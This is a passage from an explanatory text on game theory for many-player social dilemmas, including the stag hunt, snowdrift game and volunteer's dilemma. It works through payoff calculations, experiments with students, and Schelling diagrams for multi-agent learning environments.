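In every column, a hunter needs at least a one-in-five chance that all the others will turn up. A partner in a pair therefore has to turn up 20 percent of the time, while in a group of ten each of the other nine has to turn up 84 percent of the time. If draining Hume's meadow needed all thousand neighbours and gave each of them five times what they put in, each would have to be 99.8 percent sure that any particular neighbour would turn up.

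The effect of group size depends, however, on how the number of hunters required changes with it. If any two hunters could catch the stag and each stag hunter still earned 5, a larger group would be easier to coordinate, because a hunter would need just one partner out of N − 1 candidates. The cutoff would fall from 0.20 in a pair to 0.07 in a group of four and 0.02 in a group of ten. If the hunt instead required a fixed fraction of the group, the cutoff would approach that fraction as the group grew, because the share of a large group that hunts stag is nearly always close to p.

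These figures also assume that the hunters decide independently. If a hunter believes that the others will all do the same thing, perhaps because they follow the same leader, the number of hunters no longer matters. Stag is then the better choice if there is more than a one-in-five chance that the others will all hunt it.

### Extending risk dominance to larger groups

In a two-player game, a player can be evenly uncertain about the partner in only one way. With several others, a player might think that each is equally likely to cooperate or defect, independently of the rest, or that every number of cooperators is equally likely. These two beliefs lead to different extensions of risk dominance.

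One extension keeps the two-player rule and compares p* with one half, which amounts to assuming that every other player tosses a coin. Van Damme and Carlsson credit this rule to Werner Güth and Brigitte Kalkofen, who called it resistance dominance. The other extension, which economists often associate with Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, gives each value of x from 0 to N − 1 the same probability. It is easy to apply to a Schelling diagram, since the average payoff from each action is the mean height of its curve.

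The two rules disagree when four hunters must all take part. If the other three toss coins, all of them hunt stag one time in eight, so hunting stag earns 5/8 = 0.625 on average and hare is better. If x, the number of others hunting stag, is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, all three hunt stag one time in four. The mean height of the stag curve is then (0 + 0 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.25, so stag is better. The rules disagree because independent coin tosses usually leave only one or two of the other three hunting stag, and a stag hunter then earns nothing.

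Harsanyi and Selten's definition for larger groups differs from both. They imagine an observer who assumes that each player expects the others either all to hunt stag or all to hunt hare. With a stag worth 5 and a hare worth 1, a player will hunt stag if they put the chance that the others all do so above 0.2. The observer doesn't know each player's estimate and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and so predicts that each player will hunt stag with probability 0.8. Harsanyi and Selten then ask what a player should do if the others follow this prediction independently. In a group of four, hunting stag earns 5 × 0.8³ = 2.56 on average, compared with 1 for hunting hare, so stag is risk dominant.

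Güth later suggested a simpler rule, in which each player assumes that the others will all act alike and gives both possibilities equal weight. Under this rule, the number of players has no effect. Van Damme and Carlsson find this counterintuitive, and Güth conceded that the rule might leave out part of the strategic situation.

| What a player assumes about the others | Average payoff from stag, N = 4 | Largest group in which stag wins |
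|---|---|---|
| Each hunts stag with probability 0.5 | 0.625 | 3 |
| Every value of x is equally likely | 1.25 | 4 |
| Each hunts stag with probability 0.8 (Harsanyi and Selten) | 2.56 | 8 |
| All hunt stag or none do, with equal probability | 2.5 | No limit |

All four rules give the same answer for two players. Van Damme and Carlsson explain that the rules differ in larger groups because they rest on different assumptions about how closely the other players' beliefs and choices are linked. Calling an action risk dominant in a many-player game is therefore ambiguous unless the writer names the rule.

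The ambiguity doesn't affect the four-hunter game with a stag worth 10, however. In that game, hunting stag earns an average of 3.44 if the others toss coins, 2.71 if every x is equally likely, 3.42 under Harsanyi and Selten's rule, and 1.25 if the others all act alike. All four averages exceed the value of a hare, so stag is risk dominant by every rule in the table.

### How uncertainty can select an equilibrium

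Van Damme and Carlsson gave a reason for treating every number of cooperators as equally likely, which may otherwise seem arbitrary. They showed that players can be led to this belief if they are slightly unsure of the payoffs. In their model, nobody knows exactly what a hare is worth that day. Each hunter looks around the forest and estimates it with a small independent error.

Suppose again that everyone must take part and a successful stag hunt is worth 5 to each hunter. A hunter who thinks a hare is worth more than 5 will chase hares no matter what the others do. A hunter whose estimate is just under 5 knows that someone else's may well be above 5, which would ruin the stag hunt, and so also chases hares. Then a hunter with a slightly lower estimate has the same worry, and the reasoning continues downwards. The reasoning also runs upwards if a hare could be worth less than nothing because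 of the effort of catching it. Hunters with very low estimates would then always hunt stag, which makes stag more attractive to those with slightly higher estimates.

The two chains of reasoning meet at a single value. A hunter whose estimate equals that value can't tell how it compares with the others' estimates, so it is equally likely to have any rank in the group. The hunters with lower estimates will hunt stag, and their number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N − 1. The value is therefore the mean height of the stag curve, which is 5/N in this game. In a group of four, a hunter should hunt stag if hares seem to be worth less than 1.25, and in a group of ten, only if they seem to be worth less than 0.5.

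The answer is the same however small the errors are. Economists call models of this kind *global games*. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) showed in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that, in games with two players and two actions, players end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. The many-player proof assumes that hunting stag never becomes less rewarding as more people join, so it doesn't cover games where the hunters have to split the stag.

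Players can also be uncertain about the size of the group. *Group size as selection device* (De Sinopoli, Ferraris and Meroni, 2026) gives the example of people deciding whether to subscribe to an online platform for language practice, which is useful only if others subscribe. Each person has only a rough idea of how many potential subscribers there are, and a few enthusiasts will subscribe regardless. Together, these two conditions are enough to select one equilibrium. A larger expected group favours the risky action if a fixed number of participants is enough, but favours the safe action if a single defection spoils the result.

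Not every kind of uncertainty has this effect. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast their model with one closer to Rousseau's story, in which a tempting hare may run past any of the hunters. Suppose each hunter independently has a 1 percent chance of seeing a hare he can't resist, and an ordinary hare is still worth 1. A hunter who hasn't seen a tempting hare should stay at his post if 5 × 0.99^(N−1) is at least 1, which is true for groups of up to 161. Within that limit, hunting stag unless tempted is still an equilibrium, but so is always hunting hare, and this uncertainty doesn't determine which one the hunters will play.

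In the first model, the hunters' errors concern a value they all share, so a hunter with a worrying estimate has reason to think that others are worried too. In the second, a hunter learns nothing about the others' hares from his own. Van Damme and Carlsson also admit that their main argument needs hunters who can reason through many steps about one another, whereas Rousseau's hunters did not think about the next day.

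### When defectors share the prize

In the games so far, anyone who hunts hare gets none of the stag. Some researchers also use the name "stag hunt" for games in which defectors share what the cooperators produce. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008) study a public-goods game in which contributions produce nothing unless at least M of the N players contribute. Once they do, every contribution adds to a prize that all N players share equally.

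One inspiration for the many-player stag hunt is how lionesses hunt in Etosha National Park in Namibia. Two of them attack a herd from the sides and drive it towards one or two others that lie in wait. This strategy needs at least three lionesses and works better with four.

The simplest case in which free riders cause trouble is one the paper calls "three in a boat, two must row". Suppose the effort of rowing lowers a rower's payoff by 5. If at least two people row, each rower adds 4 to the payoff of everyone in the boat. If only one person rows, the effort is wasted.

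| Others who row (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), row | −5 | 3 | 7 |
| D(x), rest | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Fear arises when nobody else rows, because resting earns 0 and rowing earns −5. Greed arises when both of the others row, because resting earns 8 and rowing earns 7. A person should therefore row only if they expect exactly one other to row. Nobody rowing is an equilibrium, and so is any two rowing while the third rests. All three rowing is not an equilibrium, even though it gives them 7 each, because any one of them could earn 8 by resting. The curves thus cross twice, like those of the committee that needed a quorum, whereas the curves of the private-hare game cross only once.

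Van Damme and Carlsson list a public-goods game as an example of a stag hunt, but only if the group can keep non-contributors from enjoying the good. Pacheco and colleagues drop that condition, which allows greed. Full cooperation therefore may not be an equilibrium in a game that a paper calls a "stag hunt".

The rowing game also has two cutoff beliefs. If each of the others rows with probability p, a player does better by rowing when p is between 1/2 and 5/6. Below 1/2, the boat is too likely to go nowhere, and above 5/6, the others are too likely to move the boat without help.

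Pacheco and colleagues apply this kind of calculation to a very large population whose members meet in random groups, where the more successful choice spreads over time. In the rowing example, if fewer than half of the population row at the start, rowing dies out. If more than half do, the share of rowers settles at five sixths. If each rower instead adds less than 3.75 to each person's payoff, including their own, rowing dies out from any starting point. If each adds more than 5, a person whose two partners are rowing gains more from rowing than the effort takes away, so greed disappears and full cooperation becomes stable.

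Small populations are less favourable to cooperation. Within a group, defectors share the prize without contributing, so they always earn more than cooperators. In a large population, cooperators can make up for this because they are more often in groups that succeed. But when the whole population is a single group, they lose this advantage and always earn less.

Pacheco and colleagues give an example without a threshold, in which players form groups of ten and each contributor gets back 1.2 times what they put in. Contributing is therefore the best response whatever the others do, yet cooperators decline in any population smaller than 55. A selfish player would compare the two payoffs available to them, but in an evolutionary model a strategy spreads by doing better than its rivals. A defector earns less than they would by contributing and can still earn more than the cooperators.

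### Experiments with people

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports an experiment on how people handle this kind of risk. University students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student's payoff in dollars was 0.60, plus 0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus 0.10 times the student's own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10. The students could not communicate, and most groups learned only the lowest effort after each round.

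Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, traces this game to Rousseau's hunt, where effort is the time each hunter spends on the stag. Any effort level is an equilibrium if all players choose it, and the equilibrium at 7 is payoff dominant. If a student in a pair considers only efforts 7 and 1, choosing 7 could gain $0.60 or lose $0.60 relative to choosing 1, so the cutoff belief p* is one half. In a group of 15, p* is 0.5^(1/14), or about 0.95.

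The students played in groups of 14 to 16. They began with widely varying efforts, but within ten rounds 72 percent had reached the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7. Immediately, 84 percent chose it, and within five rounds 96 percent did. This suggests that the students had understood the game and that the risk had held them back. When effort became costly again, 84 percent fell to the lowest level within five rounds.

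Some of the same students then played in small groups, nearly all of them pairs, with the original payoffs. When partners stayed together, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, effort showed no clear trend. Group size was therefore not the only thing that helped the fixed partners, who could also choose a high effort to encourage each other to do the same in the next round. But the large groups also stayed together from round to round, and they still failed to sustain high effort.

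Crawford's explanation is that one person's low effort does much more damage in a large group. If everyone plays together, one person choosing low effort by mistake makes it best for all the others to lower their effort too. If people meet in random pairs, the same mistake affects only one partner, so high effort can survive a few mistakes as long as enough of the population keeps choosing it.

The fraction of people who must take part seems to matter as well as their number. In *Viable Nash Equilibria*, Kim, Min and Wooders varied the number of players, the number needed for success, and the payoff for staying out. De Sinopoli and colleagues report that people in that study were less willing to take the risky action when success required a larger fraction of the group. We would expect this from the cutoff beliefs.

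De Sinopoli and colleagues also describe an experiment, published by the economist Roberto Weber in 2006, that kept large groups at high effort. The groups started small and grew gradually, and Weber told newcomers how the group had played so far.

However, payoff dominance predicted behaviour better than risk dominance in a stag hunt experiment by Bolle and Spiller. They also concluded that no theory that assumes all players are alike could explain their results. The cutoff belief and every extension of risk dominance above make this assumption.

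## Free-riding in the many-player snowdrift game

The main obstacle to cooperation in the snowdrift game is that each driver would rather someone else did the digging, whereas in the stag hunt it is a lack of trust.

### Two drivers

In Doebeli and Hauert's version of the game, a benefit of b = 6 from getting home and a total labour cost of c = 4 give R = 4, S = 2, T = 6 and P = 0.

As in chicken, each driver does best by doing the opposite of the other (6 > 4 and 2 > 0), so exactly one driver shovels in each of the two pure equilibria. In the grid-world snowdrift game that Huang and colleagues use to test learning agents, a player's best response also depends on what the other players do.

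In a third equilibrium, both drivers randomise. If the other driver shovels with probability p, shovelling earns 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p on average, and staying in the car earns 6p. The two are equal at p = 1/2, where both choices earn 3 and neither driver can gain by changing. In this equilibrium, nobody shovels a quarter of the time.

The formula for the cutoff belief in the stag hunt gives the same value of p, but a stag hunter should cooperate when p is above the cutoff, while a driver should shovel when p is below it. This makes the mixture stable in a population where the more successful choice spreads. If more than half of the drivers shovel, staying in the car has the higher payoff and the number of shovellers falls. The number rises if fewer than half do, because shovelling then has the higher payoff. A population of stag hunters at its cutoff would instead drift towards all stag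 or all hare after the smallest disturbance.

### Four drivers and one job

*Cooperative Behavior in a Model of Evolutionary Snowdrift Games with N-person Interactions* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2008) extends the game to any number of players. One shoveller is still enough to clear the road, and everyone who shovels splits the cost c equally. A driver who shovels with x others gets C(x) = b − c/(x + 1). A driver who stays in the car gets D(0) = 0 if nobody else shovels and D(x) = b otherwise.

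| Others who shovel (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), shovel | 2 | 4 | 4.67 | 5 |
| D(x), stay in the car | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The curves cross once, between x = 0 and x = 1. As with two players, there is greed (6 > 5) but no fear (0 < 2).

Every pure equilibrium has exactly one shoveller. That driver earns 2 and would earn 0 by stopping, while each of the others earns 6 and would earn only 4 by helping. If two or more drivers are shovelling, any one of them would do better to stop. There are four pure equilibria, one for each driver, and the payoffs don't determine which one occurs.

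If the drivers decided in turn and each could see what the earlier ones had chosen, the first three could stay in their cars, knowing that the last would rather shovel alone than remain stuck. If they must all choose at once, they need some convention for who shovels, such as a rota, or a division of labour learned from experience.

Repeating the game makes fairer arrangements possible. Amir, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing*, point out that any arrangement with at least one shoveller is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. If the same players meet indefinitely and care enough about future rounds, they can sustain any of these arrangements by agreeing to punish a player who breaks it.

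An arrangement with one shoveller lasts even if drivers don't care about future rounds, because it is already an equilibrium. Drivers must care about the future most when two shovel, and the requirement eases as more join. This may be because each driver's share of the work shrinks as the group grows. A driver who quits a pair of shovellers saves 2 in that round, while one who quits a group of four saves only 1. Amir and colleagues conclude that the best arrangement is for everyone to shovel.

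### Why larger groups fail more often

Now suppose the drivers meet once and have no way to choose a shoveller, so each of the N drivers shovels with the same probability p. A driver who stays in the car misses out on b if none of the others shovels, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(N−1). Staying in the car therefore loses the driver b(1 − p)^(N−1) on average.

A driver who shovels is sure to get home but has to pay a share of the cost. The group as a whole pays c whenever at least one person shovels, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Each driver's average payment is one Nth of that. But a driver pays only when shovelling, which happens with probability p, so the average payment on those occasions is larger by a factor of 1/p. In equilibrium, the loss from staying in the car equals the payment from getting out:

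b(1 − p)^(N−1) = c(1 − (1 − p)^N) / (Np)

With two drivers, this gives p = 1/2 again. With four, p is about 0.22. Twice as many drivers could shovel, but each is less than half as likely to do it, so the chance that nobody shovels rises from 25 percent to 0.78⁴, or about 37 percent.

| Drivers (N) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given driver shovels | 50% | 30% | 22% | 8% | 0.8% |
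| Chance that nobody shovels | 25% | 34% | 37% | 43% | 46% |
| Average payoff | 3.00 | 3.09 | 3.13 | 3.18 | 3.20 |

Weesie and Franzen (1998), in *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma*, proved that the game has exactly one equilibrium in which everyone shovels with the same probability, and that both the chance that a given person shovels and the chance that anyone does fall as the group grows. The chance that nobody shovels levels off, however. In a very large group, the expected number of shovellers approaches the value y at which y/(e^y − 1) = c/b. Here y is about 0.76, and the chance that nobody shovels approaches 47 percent.

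Zheng and colleagues reached the same equilibrium by modelling a large population in which players copy those who earn more. They found that the share of shovellers falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, and their simulations matched this result. However, their approximate formula for large groups gives 0.5 expected shovellers in this example, not 0.76, because it treats the expected number as small. Fontanari and Santos showed in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (2024) that the formula is accurate only when the cost is nearly as large as the benefit. Their correction matches Weesie and Franzen's limit.

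The average payoff rises slightly with group size even though failure becomes more common, because the cost is spread over more people. But it falls further behind what the drivers would earn if they all shovelled, which is 4 each in a pair, 5 in a group of four and nearly 6 in a group of 100. *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies players who have different costs and know only their own. The chance of success can then rise or fall as the group grows, but no player's expected payoff falls.

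Whether larger groups fail more often depends on how the shovellers share the cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) examines tasks in which each person's cost falls faster, as more people volunteer, than it would under an equal split. Suppose the benefit is 1 and a lone volunteer pays 0.2, two pay 0.04 each and three pay 0.008 each. The chance that nobody volunteers then falls from 0.23 percent in a pair to 0.03 percent in a very large group. If the volunteers instead split a fixed cost of 0.2 equally, that chance rises from 1.2 percent in a pair to 7 percent in a very large group.

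Fontanari and Santos studied people who move between groups of different sizes and are sometimes alone. A driver alone at a snowdrift can't free-ride. Suppose drivers are always either alone or in a pair, and each either always shovels or never does. If everybody else shovels, a driver who shovels earns 2 more than a free rider when alone, and 2 less when in a pair. Free riders therefore disappear if drivers are alone more than half the time. This assumes drivers can't adjust to the number of cars, since otherwise they could shovel when alone and stay in the car when they had company.

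### The volunteer's dilemma

In some situations, helpers can't share the cost. If several people phone the police about the same crime, each still has to make a full call. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of game, in which one volunteer is enough but every volunteer bears the full cost. With b = 6 and c = 4, the defection curve is the same as in the snowdrift game, but the cooperation curve is flat at C(x) = 2.

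Each pure equilibrium still has one volunteer. If the players randomise, they volunteer less often than in the snowdrift game, because a volunteer's cost no longer falls when others volunteer too. The equilibrium condition is b(1 − p)^(N−1) = c. In a group of four, p is 0.13 and nobody volunteers 58 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when volunteers share the cost. In very large groups, the chance that nobody volunteers approaches c/b, or 67 percent.

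Diekmann connected this result with what psychologists call the diffusion of responsibility, in which bystanders fail to help because they expect someone else to. He also noticed that the mixed equilibrium yields an average of b − c = 2, which a player could guarantee by volunteering. Weesie and Franzen report that, for this reason, Harsanyi thought rational players should volunteer. But if everyone else volunteers, a player does better by not volunteering. Cost sharing weakens the case for always volunteering, because the mixed equilibrium in a group of four then yields an average of 3.13, while volunteering still guarantees only 2.

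*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) argues that people are more likely to produce a public good when failing to produce it does more damage. In the four-driver snowdrift game, if each driver's payoff for being stuck is −6 instead of 0, the chance that nobody shovels falls from 37 to 9 percent. The average payoff rises from 3.13 to 3.97, even though the drivers sometimes still get stuck.

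The names of these games overlap. Weesie and Franzen call the many-player snowdrift game a volunteer's dilemma with cost sharing, and other researchers use both names for games that need several volunteers. A reader can tell which game a paper studies by checking whether C(x) rises with x.

Neither game is a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who expects nobody else to act does better by acting. As with two drivers, a large enough cost turns the snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma. If clearing the road costs 8 instead of 4, a driver who shovels earns −2, 2, 3.33 or 4 when 0, 1, 2 or 3 others shovel, while one who stays in the car earns 0, 6, 6 or 6. Shovelling is now worse in every case, although all four drivers would earn 4 if they all did it.

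### An experiment with students

Weesie and Franzen tested their predictions with a postal questionnaire at the University of Berne, and analysed answers from 465 students. Each student made one choice in an imagined group of two, four or eight. A successful group earned each member 100 points, and volunteering cost 40 or 80 points. Some students were in a version where volunteers shared the cost, and others in one where each volunteer paid in full. These are the results with cost sharing:

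| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered at a cost of 40 | 66% | 41% | 22% |
| Predicted | 75% | 40% | 20% |
| Volunteered at a cost of 80 | 53% | 25% | 29% |
| Predicted | 33% | 13% | 6% |

As predicted, students volunteered more often when they could share the cost and when the cost was low. They also volunteered more often in pairs than in larger groups. But Weesie and Franzen found no clear difference between groups of four and eight, and when the cost was high, students volunteered far more often than predicted. Allowing for risk aversion improved the fit, but the numerical predictions were still inaccurate.

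The chance that somebody helps therefore didn't fall with group size as predicted. For a shared cost of 80, it was predicted to drop from 55 percent in pairs to 39 percent in groups of eight, but the students' answers imply a rise from 78 to 94 percent. Weesie and Franzen concluded that a victim should hope for many bystanders.

This is weak evidence about real emergencies, because the students never met and Weesie and Franzen calculated each group's chance of success from individual answers. A small excess of volunteers also greatly raises a large group's chance of success. If each of eight people volunteers with probability 0.06, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent. If the probability is 0.29, the chance is about 94 percent.

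### When one shoveller is not enough

*Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games* (Souza, Pacheco and Santos, 2009) gives an Amish community building a church and people stacking sandbags against a flood as examples of jobs that need several people. In its game, nobody benefits unless at least M of the N players cooperate. If enough do, every player receives a benefit b, and the cooperators share the work, c.

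Suppose that clearing the road takes at least two of the four drivers, and that a driver who tries alone spends 4 for nothing.

| Others who shovel (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), shovel | −4 | 4 | 4.67 | 5 |
| D(x), stay in the car | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

These payoffs follow the version in *Exerting Control in Repeated Social Dilemmas with Thresholds* (Frieswijk, Govaert and Cao, 2021). In Souza and colleagues' main version, a lone shoveller gives up after doing half the job and so loses 2 instead of 4.

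The curves now cross twice. Staying in the car is better if nobody else shovels, shovelling is better if exactly one other person does, and staying in the car is better again if two or three do. Nobody shovelling is an equilibrium, since a driver who got out alone would lose 4. Exactly two people shovelling is also an equilibrium. Each shoveller earns 4 and would earn 0 by stopping, while each of the others earns 6 and would earn 4.67 by joining in. There are six of these two-shoveller equilibria, one for each possible pair.

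Like the example of the committee that needed a quorum, this game has both fear (0 > −4) and greed (6 > 5) but is not a prisoner's dilemma, because a driver who sees one person digging gains 4 by helping.

In *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*, Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) proved a general rule connecting crossings with mixed equilibria. If the curves cross once, there is exactly one probability p at which both choices have the same expected payoff. The resulting mixture is stable if cooperation is better to the left of the crossing, as in the snowdrift game, and unstable if it is better to the right, as in a stag hunt that needs everyone. If the curves cross twice, there may be two, one or no such probabilities, depending on the sizes of the gaps between the curves.

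In the four-driver game with a threshold of two, shovelling is the better choice when each of the other drivers shovels with probability between 0.28 and 0.63. At either end of that range, shovelling and not shovelling do equally well. In a large population whose members meet in random groups of four, shovelling dies out if fewer than 28 percent shovel at the start. If more than 28 percent do, the share who shovel settles at 63 percent.

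At that level, the road stays blocked only 15 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when one shoveller is enough, and the average payoff is 4.13 instead of 3.13. Requiring more shovellers can improve the result because drivers can no longer count on one other person to clear the road. But the share of shovellers has to get past 28 percent first, whereas when one shoveller is enough, it grows from any starting point above zero.

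The height of this barrier depends on how much shovellers lose when too few turn up. With Souza and colleagues' smaller loss of 2, the barrier drops from 28 to 15 percent, while the final share of shovellers hardly changes, at 65 percent. As Souza and colleagues say, the two versions have the same kinds of equilibria, but the smaller loss makes cooperation much easier to start. If drivers lose nothing unless enough of them turn up, C(0) is 0, so fear and the barrier both disappear, and the share of shovellers rises from any positive starting point to two thirds. Peña and colleagues show that economists' models with this kind of refund always have a single stable mixture, as long as the job doesn't need every player.

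### Thresholds and group size

Souza and colleagues found the same trade-off for thresholds in general. In their calculations for groups of 20, a higher threshold increases the share of cooperators in the stable mixture but also the share needed at the start. If the cost is too large relative to the benefit, both mixtures disappear and everyone eventually defects.

A high threshold can sustain cooperation even when the total cost exceeds what any one person gains. Suppose that the job costs 8, getting home is still worth 6, and clearing the road takes at least three of the four drivers. If three drivers share the job, each bears a cost of 2.67. Under Souza and colleagues' rule, drivers who shovel when too few others do lose only their share of the minimum effort. Cooperation then survives if at least 58 percent of the population shovels at the start, and it settles at about 80 percent. With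 the same cost and a threshold of one, the game is the prisoner's dilemma described above, and shovelling always dies out.

Zheng and colleagues had found that larger groups make cooperation rarer when one shoveller is enough. Souza and colleagues also varied group size, in a population of only 50, with a threshold of five cooperators and a benefit five times the cost. As groups grew from 10 to 20 to 40, cooperation was advantageous over a narrower range of cooperator shares in the population. When the group is the whole population, cooperators always do worse than defectors, however large the benefit, as they do in Pacheco and colleagues' stag hunt. The biologist W. D. Hamilton described this effect in 1970 and called it spite.

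The Amish church is a case of this kind, because the whole community is supposed to help build it and everyone can use it. Souza and colleagues' model therefore predicts that nobody will build it. They suggest that this may be why communities often enforce participation in such projects, although their model does not include enforcement.

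## Drawing the diagram for games played over time and space

In every game so far, each player makes one choice, and a table or formula gives the payoffs. Artificial agents often play games more like simple video games, in which they move around a grid and collect rewards over dozens or hundreds of steps. No single move in such a game counts as cooperating, so to draw a Schelling diagram, researchers first have to decide which ways of playing count as cooperation and which as defection. They then run the game to find out what each one earns.

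### Cooperation as a policy

Leibo and colleagues designed a game called Gathering, in which two players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player who takes two hits leaves the game for a set time. Hits earn no reward, but the shooter has the apples to itself while the other player is out.

One shot may mean little, but constant firing is clearly an attempt to get rid of the other player. Leibo and colleagues therefore measured how often each policy fires and proposed two thresholds. A policy that fires less often than the lower threshold counts as cooperating, one that fires more often than the higher threshold counts as defecting, and one in between counts as neither.

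Each player now chooses a whole policy instead of a single move. R, S, T and P are the average total rewards when two players each follow their chosen policy for an episode, meaning one complete run of the game. Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Greed arose because a player who removed a peaceful rival got all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive players took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player with an aggressive rival got none.

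For larger groups, four payoffs are not enough. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues studied a similar game with many agents and drew a Schelling diagram instead. Its two curves showed the average payoffs of agents that used the beam and of agents that did not. A year later, Hughes and colleagues based a general definition on such diagrams.

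### The conditions for a sequential social dilemma

A *sequential social dilemma* consists of a game, a set of cooperating policies and a set of defecting policies, with no policy in both sets. It must meet the same three conditions as a single-choice dilemma: C(N−1) > D(0), C(N−1) > C(0), and fear or greed. Here, C(x) and D(x) are average rewards over whole episodes.

In Hughes and colleagues' R_c and R_d notation, where the number in parentheses is the total number of cooperators in the group, the second condition is R_c(N) > R_c(0). But R_c(0) is undefined, because it would be the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none. The right-hand side should be the payoff of a lone cooperator, which is R_c(1), or C(0).

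The notation can also make a game appear to have fear when it doesn't. Hughes and colleagues define fear as R_d(i) > R_c(i) for small enough i. If i counts all the cooperators, the smallest i for which R_c(i) is defined is 1. In the earlier snowdrift game with four drivers, a lone shoveller earns R_c(1) = 2 and the others earn R_d(1) = 6, so the game appears to have fear.

The same mistake at the other end of the diagram makes the stag hunt appear to have greed. The correct comparison here is between C(0) = 2 and D(0) = 0, and since C(0) is larger, there is no fear.

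Later papers have copied the notation. Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) repeat the condition with R_c(0) in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, as do Guo and colleagues in their main definition. But Guo and colleagues convert the notation correctly in an appendix, with C(x) = R_c(x+1) and D(x) = R_d(x).

Perolat and colleagues have a related problem with their axis. They plot the payoff of agents that don't fire against the number of *other* agents that don't fire. But they also say the curve reaches a point where none of the N agents fires, which is possible only if the axis also counts the agent whose payoff is plotted.

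### Measuring the curves

Once researchers have chosen a cooperating policy and a defecting policy, they can measure the curves by running the game with every possible mixture of the two, from no cooperators to N. They run each mixture many times, because starting positions and other random events affect the result, and average the rewards of the cooperators and the defectors separately.

A group with k cooperators and at least one defector gives one point on each curve, C(k−1) and D(k), as long as k is at least 1. With four agents, k ranges from 0 to 4. The groups with one, two or three cooperators give two points each, the group with none gives only D(0), and the group with four gives only C(3), for a total of eight points.

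The policies themselves can come from training, from hand-written rules or from language models.

Leibo and colleagues produced cooperators and defectors by training agents under different conditions. Agents that learned to play Gathering with plentiful apples, or with hits that removed a player only briefly, rarely fired and served as cooperators. Those trained with scarce apples and long removals served as defectors. Hughes and colleagues instead changed what some agents could do. In a game about cleaning a river, for example, they made defectors by removing the ability to clean, and gave the other agents a small reward for the group's success to encourage cooperation. Trained agents can usually move around and collect things well, but what they do depends on how and for how long they trained.

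Huang and colleagues wrote simple rules for a cooperator and a defector in each of their games. They do not state which policies produced their published diagrams, but they define cooperation and defection by the same goals that the rules pursue. Anyone can read such rules and reproduce the result. But simple rules may be clumsy, so a cooperator's low payoff may come from playing badly rather than from the decision to cooperate.

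Guo and colleagues told some copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. This is convenient for complicated games in which good rules are hard to write. But the instruction specifies only an aim, and the agent has to work out how to achieve it. An agent that cares about the group may fail to discover how to help, yet it still counts as a cooperator in the diagram.

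### Six snowdrifts on a grid

Huang and colleagues' *Markov Snowdrift* has four agents on an 8×8 grid with six snowdrifts in random cells. The name comes from Markov games, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the players' actions. At each step, an agent can stay where it is, move one cell, or remove a snowdrift from its cell. Each removal gives each of the four agents a reward of 6, and the agents who removed the drift split a penalty of 4 equally. The game ends when all six drifts are gone or after 50 steps. The agents cannot communicate.

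The hand-written cooperator keeps going to the nearest drift and removing it. The defector takes random actions but never removes a drift.

If we assume the cooperators always finish in time, we can calculate the curves without running the game. When at least one agent cooperates, all six drifts disappear and everyone receives 6 × 6 = 36. The x + 1 cooperators bear the total cost of 6 × 4 = 24, so their average payoff is C(x) = 36 − 24/(x + 1), whether they remove the drifts together or separately. A defector earns D(x) = 36 if anyone else cooperates and D(0) = 0 otherwise.

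| Others who cooperate (x) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C(x), remove drifts | 12 | 24 | 28 | 30 |
| D(x), leave them | 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Each number is six times the payoff in the four-driver game with a single job. The game has greed (36 > 30) but no fear (0 < 12). If agents can choose only between these two policies, every pure equilibrium has one cooperator, who earns 12 while the others earn 36.

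Huang and colleagues' published diagram has the same pattern. Cooperating gives the higher payoff when nobody else cooperates, and defecting does when at least one other player cooperates. In another experiment, which allows a closer check of two values, they trained a reference agent at length with fixed partners so that it could learn its best response. The agent averaged 12.0 with three defectors and 36.0 with three hand-written cooperators, which are exactly C(0) and D(3). One agent therefore had time to clear the whole grid alone, and three cooperators could clear it without help.

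A less efficient lone cooperator could run out of time before clearing every drift. Each drift it missed would lower its own payoff by 2 and each defector's by 6. The gap between D(1) and C(0) would shrink, but the curves would keep their order as long as the cooperator cleared at least one drift.

Kong and colleagues use nearly the same game under the name Sequential Snowdrift Game. It has the same grid, number of drifts, time limit and rewards, but in their description the agent that removes a drift loses 4. If only one agent removes each drift, this difference doesn't change the curves. They also test a larger version with eight agents, twelve drifts, a 12×12 grid and 70 steps.

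### One stag or two

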